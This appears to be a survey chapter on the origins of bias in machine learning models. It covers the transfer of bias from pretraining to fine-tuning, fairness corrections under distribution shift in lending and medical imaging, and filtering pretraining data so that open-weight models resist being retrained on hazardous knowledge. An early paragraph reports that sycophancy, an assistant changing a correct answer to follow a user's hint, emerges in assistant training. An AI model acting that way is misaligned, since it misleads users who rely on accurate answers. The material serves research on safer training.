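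Deep biases affected 9.8% of the requests after pretraining and 12.6% after all the later training, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Most deep biases therefore seem to come from pretraining, and most shallow ones from later stages. When Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give more varied answers, deep biases fell by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. Shallow biases were much more common to begin with, so these figures may exaggerate how much harder the deep ones are to remove. The researchers searched the fine-tuning data for the examples responsible, but could trace only a small fraction of the biases to a particular example.

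*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested this more directly by swapping the fine-tuning data between models. The models' cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people, mostly stayed with the pretrained model rather than following the fine-tuning data. Sycophancy appears to originate later. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), pretrained models almost never change a correct answer to follow a user's hint, and the habit emerges in the training that turns them into assistants. Filtering flattery out of the pretraining text would therefore probably target the wrong stage.

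### What the developer can reach

Knowing the source of a fault doesn't help a developer who has no access to it. This problem affects suppliers of data as well as buyers of models. Defrance and colleagues point out that a supplier of corrected data can't guarantee that the people who train on it won't introduce a new bias.

In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at LinkedIn, also consider two practical matters, how much the developer knows about people's group membership and how much engineering effort each intervention takes. A company may have group information for nobody, for a small sample of volunteers that it can use to tune a model, for all its training data, or for everyone the model makes a decision about. They argue that corrections to a finished model are the easiest to test and to reuse across many models,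 while changes to training require knowledge of each model and changes to the data require knowledge of each feature. They didn't measure effort, because it depends on the organization.

They did measure the value of group data, in nearly 400 variations covering more than 20 methods, ten data sets and two kinds of model. Their fairness measure was predictive parity, which requires that people with the same score, for example 70%, have the outcome equally often whichever group they belong to. Methods that used no group data did little better than ordinary tuning for accuracy. The table shows on how many of the ten data sets each level of access to group data beat every method that needed less.

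| Group data available for | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning only | 7 | 1 |
| Training and tuning | 3 | 7 |
| Training, tuning and every decision | 7 | 8 |

The choice of model often mattered more than the correction. On six census data sets, boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, were both fairer and more accurate than neural networks. This fits Chen and colleagues' advice to try a different model before constraining the current one. But a lender that cares about true positive rates can't rely on these results. The invented lender already satisfies predictive parity, because each band repays at the same rate in both groups, but it still has a gap in true positive rates.

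### Correcting at several layers

If faults can enter at several stages, a developer might reasonably make corrections at every stage. In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested this approach by comparing nine single corrections with 50 combinations of two or three, each from a different stage. They used four standard data sets on income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing, and judged the results by nine measures of fairness.

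Adding more corrections did not reliably improve fairness. Two corrections usually gave better fairness scores than one, but one came out ahead in 44% of comparisons. Three beat two only half the time, and did worse on predictive performance 75% of the time. Results also depended heavily on which corrections were combined. The combination of three that appeared most often among the ten best for each measure differed only in its last step from the one that appeared most often among the ten worst.

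The extra corrections made predictions worse for both groups. Accuracy fell by about the same amount in each, but the F1 score fell from 69% to 61% for the advantaged group and from 63% to 49% for the disadvantaged group. The advantaged group more often got undeserved unfavorable decisions, while the disadvantaged group more often got undeserved favorable ones. On the income data, 13 corrections or combinations narrowed the gap in false negative rates between men and women. Ten of them raised the rate for men, women or both, so only three narrowed the gap by improving predictions for both.

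Ghai and colleagues used default settings and one simple kind of model, and they combined corrections without asking what was wrong in each data set. Their experiment is therefore evidence against combining corrections indiscriminately, but not against matching several corrections to several known faults. Two other papers offer similar evidence. *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a case in which a change to the data alone made the model almost fair, and later steps added little. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), combining a correction during training with one afterward generally gave results between those of each correction used alone.

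A second correction may add nothing, as the lender's case shows. Reweighing its records changes the estimated repayment rates but not the order of the bands within each group. If the lender then sets separate cut-offs to equalize true positive rates while keeping its current approvals, it approves the same bands in the same proportions as it would without reweighing.

### How much a developer can find out

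The main objection to diagnosing first is that developers often can't do it. Chen and colleagues concede that noise and bias are hard to estimate without assumptions about the data. In their income example, one method put the noise for men at 4% or less, while another put it at 10% or more.

A performance gap between groups may not even indicate a fault. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups whose circumstances differ. If the records also leave people out systematically, comparing groups can mislead unless the analyst makes assumptions about who is missing and why. A lender has this problem whenever it studies only the borrowers it approved.

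People may also be bad at guessing causes. Black and colleagues asked 37 students, all with some training in machine learning, to explain a harm in a field of their choice and suggest a remedy. One team blamed a form with only three racial categories for unequal child-welfare assessments of Black families, though it's hard to see how the form could have caused them. The students had 30 minutes and no model to examine, so the exercise tested their guesses more than their ability to diagnose. But professionals have struggled too. Investigators looking into the American lender Upstart, under a 2020 agreement, found that its model approved Black and white applicants at different rates. They tried many combinations of features and found a fairer model that was somewhat less accurate, but Upstart had already updated its own model by then.

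Defenders of diagnosis can reply that a partial answer is often enough. A developer can estimate variance by retraining on different samples of the same records, and can see whether the gap shrinks as the data grows. Any two models that use the same features have the same noise, so comparing their gaps shows which has the larger difference in bias and variance, even when the noise is unknown. Pfohl and colleagues add that statistical tests can help check some causal assumptions when the full causal structure is unknown. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes a tool for planting a known fault in clean data and checking whether a correction recovers the right model, though this covers only the faults developers think of planting.

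Even measuring the gap in approval rates beforehand is useful. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied separate cut-offs to models in fields including lending, health care and education. The cut-offs narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5. Four cases are too few to establish a rule. The five failures among the large gaps also had causes that a developer could check. In each, the gap narrowed when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the cut-offs on records the model hadn't trained on.

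Skipping the diagnosis still requires causal assumptions. A lender that reweights its records to make group membership and repayment unrelated is assuming that the link between them shouldn't influence its decisions, and one that equalizes true positive rates is assuming that its repayment records measure the right thing.

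## Whether an early correction survives later training

A few well-funded organizations pretrain large language models, and many others adapt those models to their own tasks. A correction that one developer makes in pretraining protects every later use of the model, provided that adapting the model doesn't overwrite the correction or bring the original fault back. Otherwise, everyone who adapts the model has to deal with the fault again.

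*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) defines the bias transfer hypothesis as the theory that stereotypes a model absorbs in pretraining turn into harmful behavior on specific tasks after fine-tuning. If the theory is right, weakening the stereotypes in a pretrained model should make the fine-tuned model fairer.

### A bias that fine-tuning restores

Steed and colleagues tested this prediction on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained to fill in missing words. They fine-tuned it for two tasks. The first was to identify a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The data set held more than 400,000 biographies, and the researchers measured bias as the true positive rate for biographies that had used "she" divided by the rate for those that had used "he". The second task was to decide whether a comment from Wikipedia's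 discussion pages was toxic. For this task, they measured how much more often the model flagged harmless comments containing one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

They also measured the model's stereotypes before any fine-tuning. For occupations, they compared the probabilities it gave to "he" and "she" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". For identity terms, they had it complete sentences about people from each group and scored how negative its words were.

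Then they altered the pretrained model. One method, SentDebias, finds the directions v₁, v₂, … in the model's internal representations that are most associated with a bias, and subtracts them from each representation h:

h − γ Σ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ.

At γ = 1, this removes the part of h that lies along those directions, and higher values overshoot. In other versions, the researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent each word, or removed all pretraining by replacing every weight with a random one. They fine-tuned every version on the same data.

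SentDebias weakened the stereotypes as intended, but the fine-tuned models behaved almost exactly as before. However strongly the researchers applied the correction, the models were still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. Even at γ = 50, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the original pattern. The model with no pretraining developed nearly the same biases (a correlation of 0.93). In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pretraining lowered the typical bias somewhat, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink.

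To find out where the remaining bias came from, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression across all the versions:

log(ratio of true positive rates) = β₀ + β₁ × (stereotype before fine-tuning) + β₂ × (share of "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data) + adjustments for model version and test sentence.

β₁ was the smaller effect in both tasks, which suggests that pretraining was not mainly responsible. Weakening the stereotype by about as much as SentDebias had done for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio, compared with 6.5% for a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation. In the toxicity task, false alarms rose 3.7% with a large increase in negative associations and 6.3% with a 10% increase in the share of toxic comments among those that mentioned the group.

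Simple corrections to the fine-tuning data also failed. When the researchers evened out the pronouns within each occupation, the biases barely changed. When they deleted every comment mentioning an identity term, the pretrained model remained biased against the same groups. It classified the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because of how people use the word on the web. Deleting the comments worked only for the model with no pretraining, and even a few remaining mentions restored its bias.

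So in the toxicity task, either stage of training could produce the bias without the other, which limits what the main result can prove. Correcting the pretrained model may achieve nothing because the fine-tuning data reintroduces the bias, but the correction might still be necessary once that data is fixed. Steed and colleagues also never pretrained a model on corrected text. They either edited the weights of a model already pretrained on ordinary text or skipped pretraining.

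### Corrections that partly carry over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had earlier obtained more hopeful results with a different kind of early correction. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task with a penalty for bias, discarded the final part that produces the labels, and fine-tuned the rest on other data with no penalty. For hate speech, the first stage minimized

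loss + α Σ φ(w, x)²,

where φ(w, x) is how much the model's prediction for text x changes when a group word w, such as "Muslim", is removed. The model therefore learned to judge a post without leaning on those words.

They used posts from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table shows the sum of the gaps between each group word's false alarm rate and the overall rate, measured on a large set of artificial test sentences. Lower is better.

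| Early data → final data | No early task | Early task without penalty | Early task with penalty | Penalty on the final task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → more of Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The correction clearly survived when the later data came from the same source. When the source changed, most of the improvement came from having an extra training task at all, and the penalty itself contributed less than the variation between runs. Correcting the final task directly worked much better in all three cases.

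Other results were mixed. An early correction helped a model judge tweets in African American English more fairly than correcting the final task directly did. In coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), it didn't offset the bias that the early task had added. Attempts to correct several biases at once were unstable, and one combination produced unusable models in five of six runs.

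Jin and colleagues also investigated why any of the correction's effect survived fine-tuning. The correction reduced both the model's reliance on group words and the gradient of that reliance, so small changes to the weights hardly affected it. The reliance was therefore slow to return during fine-tuning. Freezing the corrected weights to preserve the effect usually made bias worse, perhaps because a model that can't adjust its internal representations relies on crude cues instead.

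### When nobody changes the weights

Many people adapt a model only by writing prompts. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a model's biases when it is adapted this way. They tested four Llama, Falcon and Mistral models, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, on 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either person.

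For each of 40 occupations, researchers measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They first used the probabilities the model gave to each continuation, then asked it a multiple-choice question, with or without a few worked examples. For every model, the correlation between the original biases and those after prompting was at least 0.94. In a separate question-answering test, the correlations were also very high for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

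These correlations describe the pattern of bias but are a poor measure of its size. Asking the largest Llama model a plain question cut its average bias from 22% to 10%, but the occupations it associated with men and women stayed largely the same. Including up to 100 worked examples in the smaller Llama's prompt, some of which contradicted the stereotypes, reduced its bias by as much as half, while the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above. Stating the reverse stereotype outright, for instance that most drummers are women, did break the pattern in that model, but a similar statement left Falcon's pattern mostly intact. None of the prompts worked consistently across models and groups, and instructions against bias in hiring have the same problem.

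Sivakumar and colleagues warn that earlier studies could lead people to think bias in a pretrained model doesn't matter, but their findings are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of labeled biographies changes the weights and supplies new associations between gender and work, whereas a prompt leaves the weights as they were, along with whatever associations the model had already learned. A company that only writes prompts should expect to inherit the model's biases, while one that fine-tunes on a large set of its own examples should worry at least as much about biases in those examples.

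The two studies also measure different things. Steed and colleagues changed the pretrained model and looked for an effect. Sivakumar and colleagues changed only the prompts and compared biases before and after, and they state that their results show correlation rather than cause. The unmodified RoBERTa also showed a correlation between early and late bias, of 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. In the regression, stereotypes shared by both sets of training data explained most of this correlation.

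Changing the weights isn't always enough to remove a bias. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been fine-tuned on a broad mix of requests and answers. The average bias fell from 41% to 34% in one and from 31% to 29% in the other, but the pattern across occupations had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the original. A likely explanation is that general instruction data contains little about whether a carpenter is a man, so training on it does little to change the model's associations. If so, the effect of later training depends on how directly its examples bear on the behavior. That would also fit the results of Baines and colleagues, whose models mostly stopped following their charter after 164 later examples that favored profit.

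### Knowledge a model never learned

Stereotypes appear in many kinds of text, so later data can easily reteach them, whereas specialist knowledge is rarer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model that had never learned about a hazardous subject would stay ignorant of it after release, when anyone can download the weights and train them further.

Researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text without documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. The researchers then tested the models with public questions on related knowledge that is not itself dangerous. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects.

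Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of a topic. The filtered models also substantially resisted deliberate retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what corrections to finished models had withstood.

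O'Brien and colleagues note that 300 million tokens is still not much. Someone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one, and they expect the main obstacle to be the cost and expertise needed to collect good training text.

A more basic weakness of filtering was that when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as readily as the unfiltered one did. A model that can search the web may therefore recover much of what the filter kept out. Circuit breaking helped with this problem, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up when the researchers both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt. The researchers also tried adding false documents about the subject to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

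These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, whose strictest filter made a model comply with more harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of the models from that project and confirmed that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to retrain. They suggest that the results differ because the filters were meant to prevent different things. Precise facts come from a few documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't learn the facts any other way. A propensity, such as being rude or going along with a bad request, doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere.

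This is a hypothesis, and the line between knowledge and propensities is not sharp. In Li and colleagues' invented world of drugs, a model worked out forbidden facts from permitted ones. Propensities can also last if developers add good examples, and the behavior that Tice and colleagues taught in pretraining mostly lasted. But the distinction explains why a developer might succeed in filtering out a technical subject and fail to filter out sycophancy.

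### Stronger versions of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and pretrained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model that had "unlearned" medicine after pretraining. The advantage of filtering over unlearning also grew with model size.

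Rathi and Radford gave their filtered and unfiltered models the same training to refuse medical questions. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. Models trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy to teach when a model only has to tell familiar from unfamiliar material. Recognizing toxicity is harder, because toxic text uses words the model has seen many times in innocent settings.

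Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained the model to be worse at medicine during pretraining. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. This method corrects both the training data and the training objective. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

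| Weights in the model | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Unlearning after filtered pretraining | Suppression during filtered pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, relearning took about 20 times as much text after suppression as after document filtering alone. Suppression caused little loss in general ability and a somewhat larger loss in biology. Starting it late in pretraining made it even harder to undo, but in larger models, suppression that started early was nearly as hard to undo and did less damage to other subjects.

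In absolute terms, though, two million tokens is a small amount, about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. In a longer test on medical questions, the suppressed model also ended up level with the one trained on token-filtered text. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in "Deep Ignorance" because the subject, model size and standard for catching up all differ.

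Researchers also disagree about why filtering lasts. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the "Deep Ignorance" models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse without any change in what either model knew. If they are right, slow relearning in one test is weak evidence that a model will relearn slowly in every test. Their finding concerns people who set out to defeat a safeguard, and doesn't contradict the result that ordinary fine-tuning left the filtered models ignorant.

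### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Nobody has yet run the most direct test on a current model. Researchers would pretrain two copies of the same model from scratch on text that differs only in the correction. For a gender bias, one copy would learn from ordinary text and the other from text in which professions and pronouns are unrelated. Separate versions of each copy would then go through one of four conditions: no later training, or later training on general instruction data, data that contains the bias, or data that corrects it. The researchers would measure the bias with the same test throughout and repeat every combination several times, since chance differences between runs can look like real effects.

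The difference between the two copies should vanish after a modest amount of general training if early correction is wasted. If early correction protects later uses, the difference should last through general training and take many biased examples to erase. The copies given corrective data would show whether fixing the later stage makes the earlier one irrelevant or whether both need attention, as in the toxicity task. The researchers should also put the same effort into a late correction alone, because an early correction that survives may still be a poor use of money.

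Several existing experiments use parts of this design. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* swapped instruction data between two pretrained models, but the models differed in many ways besides their pretraining text. The paper mentions pretraining the same model on different texts, but calls that costly and unrealistic.

Sam and colleagues came closer to testing this, because they gave all their models the same instruction tuning and math fine-tuning, regardless of when the safety material was introduced. The differences between the models were clearest after the math training, which is good evidence that choices made in pretraining can outlast later stages. However, models that started on the safety material earlier also saw more of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. It also used a standard set of later training data that included safety examples,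 and didn't vary whether that data supported or opposed the early correction.

Cost is a weaker objection than it was. Tice and colleagues paid roughly $35,000 per model, so three runs of each copy would cost about $210,000 before any later training. The experiment would answer the question for models with about 7 billion weights. A single size wouldn't be enough to predict what happens in a commercial model, because the suppression that Glarou and Jaggi tested became harder to undo in larger models, while unlearning did not. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several sizes to see whether the early correction's effect grows or fades as models get larger.

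## Whether a correction holds in a new population

A correction can fail even if nobody retrains the model. In lending, for example, each group's error rates depend on who applies as well as on the model and its cut-offs. Those rates may change if a lender sets its cut-offs using applicants from one city and then opens a branch in another, or if its applicants in the same city change.

A correction can hold in a new population, stop working, or become harmful, depending on what has changed and which measure of fairness the developers chose.

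### Kinds of shift

Let A be a person's group, X the features and Y the outcome. Let S be the population, where S = 0 is the source, in which the developers built and corrected the model, and S = 1 is the target, in which they use it. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sorts distribution shifts by which of A, X and Y the change of population affects directly.

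| Shift | What differs between the populations | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | How common each group is | The patients are older |
| Covariate | The features of people who are alike in whatever causes those features | A clinic uses a different camera |
| Label | The outcomes of people who are alike in whatever causes those outcomes | A disease is more common, or doctors diagnose it differently |

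A compound shift combines two or more of these. For example, a new scanner may produce different images and also reach some groups of patients before others, so the mix of patients and their health change along with the images. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* classifies shifts differently and adds concept shift, a change in P(Y | X), where people with the same features now have different outcomes.

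Schrouff and colleagues use known results to state when a fairness gap will be the same in both populations. Here V stands for the model's inputs, ⟂ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

- The demographic parity gap carries over if V ⟂ S | A. Within each group, people's inputs must have the same distribution in both populations.
- The equalized odds gap carries over if V ⟂ S | Y, A. Here the inputs need to match only among people who share both a group and an outcome, such as reliable borrowers in group B.

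These conditions guarantee that a gap stays the same, but it can also stay the same by chance. A purely demographic shift satisfies both conditions. If group B shrank from half of the lender's applicants to a quarter, the approval and error rates within each group wouldn't change, although the lender's profit would. A recession that lowered the high band's repayment rate would satisfy only the condition for demographic parity, because the same people would get loans but the true positive rates would change.

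### The lender after a shift

Suppose the lender has set a separate cut-off for each group, equalizing the true positive rates at 67.2% while keeping its existing approvals. It approves everyone in the high band of each group and 65% of group B's middle band, which amounts to 50% of group A and 46% of group B.

Now suppose a large employer closes, and the number of people in group B who would repay falls from 500 to 300. Suppose also that repayers and defaulters each keep their old spread across the bands, so 36% of B's repayers are still in the high band, for example. The lender still approves 67.2% of B's repayers, and the true positive rates remain equal. But the approval rate combines repayers and defaulters:

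P(Ŷ = 1 | B) = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

where π is the share of the group who would repay, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. When π falls from 50% to 30%, B's approval rate drops from 46% to 37.5%, and the gap with group A triples from 4 points to 12.5.

A different change has nearly the opposite effect. Suppose people in each band repay as often as before, but B's applicants have lower incomes and the bands now hold 100, 300 and 600 people. B's true positive rate then falls to 53.1%, and the gap the lender had closed reopens to 14 points.

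| Group B | Before | Fewer repayers, same spread | Lower bands, same repayment rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the high, middle and low bands | 200, 400, 400 | 136, 368, 496 | 100, 300, 600 |
| Repayment rate in each band | 90%, 60%, 20% | 79%, 39%, 10% | 90%, 60%, 20% |
| True positive rate | 67.2% | 67.2% | 53.1% |
| False positive rate | 24.8% | 24.8% | 14.4% |
| Approval rate | 46% | 37.5% | 29.5% |
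| Lender's total profit | 264 | −19 | 243 |

When repayers become rarer, the scores are wrong for group B and the lender loses money, but the correction still equalizes the true positive rates. It stops doing so when the bands change, even though the scores remain as accurate as before. A lender that monitored only the accuracy of its scores would therefore detect the first change but miss the one that makes the correction fail. To equalize the rates again after the change in bands, it would have to approve about 96% of B's middle band instead of 65%, which would lower its profit to 188.

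The lender may also struggle to tell which change has happened, because it can count the applicants in each band immediately but learns who repays only years later. Suppose it sees 136, 368 and 496 people in B's bands. Repayers may have become rarer while repayers and defaulters are each spread across the bands as before, in which case the true positive rate is still 67.2%. But the same counts could also arise with each band still repaying at its old rate, in which case the true positive rate has fallen to 60.1%. Some counts would rule out the first explanation. The middle band used to hold 48% of B's repayers and 32% of its defaulters, so with those spreads unchanged, no mixture of the two could leave only 300 of the 1,000 applicants in it.

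### When outcomes become rarer in one group

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case in which the rate of a positive outcome, such as loan repayment, may change by a different amount in each group, while the distribution of features among people with the same group and outcome stays the same. They prove that equalized odds and equal opportunity then carry over exactly to the new population, with no adjustment.

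Demographic parity usually doesn't. If a rule equalizes approval rates both before and after such a shift, and its decisions carry some information about outcomes in both groups, the changes in the groups' repayment shares must satisfy

(change in A) / (change in B) = (TPR_B − FPR_B) / (TPR_A − FPR_A).

For the lender, the right side is 42.4/52.0, or about 0.82, so if B's repayment share fell by 20 points, the gap in approval rates would stay the same only if A's share happened to fall by about 16 points at the same time. Asiaee and Aryan also show that predictive parity can drift, because the share of approved applicants who repay depends on how many repayers there are among all applicants.

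An organization that has to maintain demographic parity can reset its cut-offs. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method that needs the features and group membership of people in the new population but not their outcomes. It first estimates the new share of positive outcomes in each group, π′, from the distribution of scores. It then corrects each old probability p to

p′ = w₁p / (w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)p), with w₁ = π′/π and w₀ = (1 − π′)/(1 − π).

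In B's middle band, with π = 0.5 and π′ = 0.3, a repayment probability of 60% becomes 39%, which matches the table. Finally, the method picks a cut-off for each group to equalize approval rates with as few estimated errors as possible.

On artificial data, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 3 percentage points however far the researchers shifted the outcomes, while the demographic parity gap grew from almost nothing to more than 20. In one test on census records, the new cut-offs reduced the demographic parity gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. Correcting the probabilities did little to improve demographic parity. On the artificial data, equalizing approval rates with the old scores left a gap of 2.3 points, compared with 2.0 for the full method. Both methods increased the equalized odds gap, which rose from about 3 points to about 15 with the full method.

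Resetting the cut-offs can also be expensive. To approve half of group B after the employer closes, the lender would have to accept 364 of the 368 people in the middle band, most of whom would default. Its loss would grow from 19 units to 198.

The theorem is sound, but the experiments can't show how often it applies, because Asiaee and Aryan resampled their data to keep the distribution of features the same among people with the same group and outcome. A real shift may break this assumption, and corrections that rely on it can then do harm. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a method designed for label shift may make a model's probabilities much worse if the real cause is covariate shift. The lender would make this mistake if it lowered its estimate for B's middle band to 39% when people in that band were still repaying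 60% of the time. The paper also presents a method for distinguishing the two kinds of shift, which worked well on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

### Skin conditions in four countries

Schrouff and colleagues found that real medical shifts can be much messier than either of the lender's. They trained a model to recognize 26 common skin conditions, plus an "other" category, from photographs and basic patient information. The training data was 12,024 cases from an online dermatology service with 17 sites in two American states. They tested the model on 1,843 cases from Colombia and 21,661 from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

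The table shows how often the right condition was among the model's top three suggestions, averaged over ten training runs.

| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

In the United States, the largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points, small enough that a hospital could reasonably have considered the model fair. The largest gap was 12.86 points in Colombia and about 21 in Australia and New Zealand.

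To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a simple diagram of causes, in which age and sex influence which condition a patient has, and all three influence how the photographs look. They then tested whether the change of country directly affected each variable. For diagnoses, they trained a classifier to predict a patient's country from age and sex, and used its predictions to reweight the patients until both countries had a similar mix of ages and sexes. If a diagnosis was still more common in one country, age and sex couldn't explain the difference. Formally, they tested whether P(Y | A, S = 0) = P(Y | A, S = 1), where Y is the diagnosis, A is age and sex, and S is the country. They tested the photographs in the same way, but balanced diagnoses as well.

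Colombian patients were older than American patients, three of the 27 categories differed in frequency after the reweighting, and the photographs differed too. Among older women with the same diagnosis, for example, the typical American case had three photographs and the typical Colombian case five. This was a compound shift, and neither condition for carrying over a fairness gap held.

The tests are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. When the researchers compared random parts of the American data with each other, the tests raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. When they removed some younger acne patients from one set, the tests correctly found a change in ages and diagnoses but not in photographs. But with few records, a test can easily miss a real difference. The results also depend on the diagram of causes, and the researchers could test only variables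 that both countries had recorded.

### A correction that made matters worse

The skin model had no fairness correction and just happened to treat age groups alike in the American data. Schrouff and colleagues tested a correction on a model for intensive care. They trained the model on records from a Boston hospital's general medical, surgical and trauma units to predict from a patient's first 24 hours whether the patient would stay longer than three days. They then applied it to 10,442 patients in the cardiac units.

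Accuracy differed by about 7 points between the best-served and worst-served age groups in both the general and the cardiac units, but the groups ranked differently. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse served in the general units and among the better served in the cardiac units. The researchers then adjusted the finished model's predictions to equalize the odds across age groups in the general units.

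| | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest accuracy gap between age groups | About 7 points | 0.8 points | About 7 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalized odds gap | About 5 points | Almost 0 | 5 points | 16 points |

The correction looked close to perfect in the general units but tripled the equalized odds gap in the cardiac units. It probably compensated for errors specific to the general units, and so introduced new errors where those didn't exist. A similar correction for demographic parity also worked almost perfectly in the general units but gave no improvement in the cardiac units.

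This is strong evidence that a correction that succeeds in one population can fail in another. It doesn't show that adjusting finished predictions transfers less well than correcting the data or the objective, because the researchers only adjusted finished predictions.

They trained a new version of the skin model on the American and Australian cases together, which roughly doubled the training set, and tested it in Colombia. Overall accuracy there came closer to accuracy on the training populations, but the age gap hardly changed. When only the top suggestion counted, the gap in Colombia was 11.5 points for the original model and 11.4 for the new one. Adding the Australian cases also introduced a new mismatch, because it made cancers more common in the training data than in Colombia.

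Schrouff and colleagues conclude that developers should look beyond algorithms, and consider remedies at five stages:

- When choosing a problem, they can prefer tasks where an unfair model would do less harm, or where clinical safeguards exist.
- They can collect some data early from the places where they expect to use the model, and run the tests before choosing a correction.
- They can predict something less consequential than the final outcome, such as the outline of a lesion instead of a diagnosis.
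- During training, they can use methods designed for a particular shift if its assumptions hold.
- After installing the model, they can first run it without letting it affect care, then retrain it for the site if necessary and keep monitoring it.

These proposals are sensible, but the researchers tested only a few of the techniques. They have direct evidence that the problem is serious, but much less evidence about which remedy works.

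### Why the fairest model at home may be unfair elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested corrections made during training. They mainly used chest X-rays, from which a neural network can infer a patient's age, sex and race far better than a radiologist can. A model may use this information as a shortcut, for example by predicting an enlarged heart because a patient is older rather than because the X-ray shows one.

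The researchers trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital, using four tasks (recognizing one of three conditions, or the absence of any finding) and four ways of grouping patients (by age, sex, race, or sex and race together). For each combination, they compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Two changed which examples counted most, either by resampling the groups or by giving more weight to groups with high losses. Two others changed the objective to penalize the model if a second network could identify a patient's group from the model's internal representation. The last averaged the model's weights over the course of training, which often improves performance on new data.

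The measure of fairness was how often the models missed illness in each group. With ordinary training, the models missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. On new X-rays from the same hospital, several of the corrections closed such gaps with little loss of overall performance.

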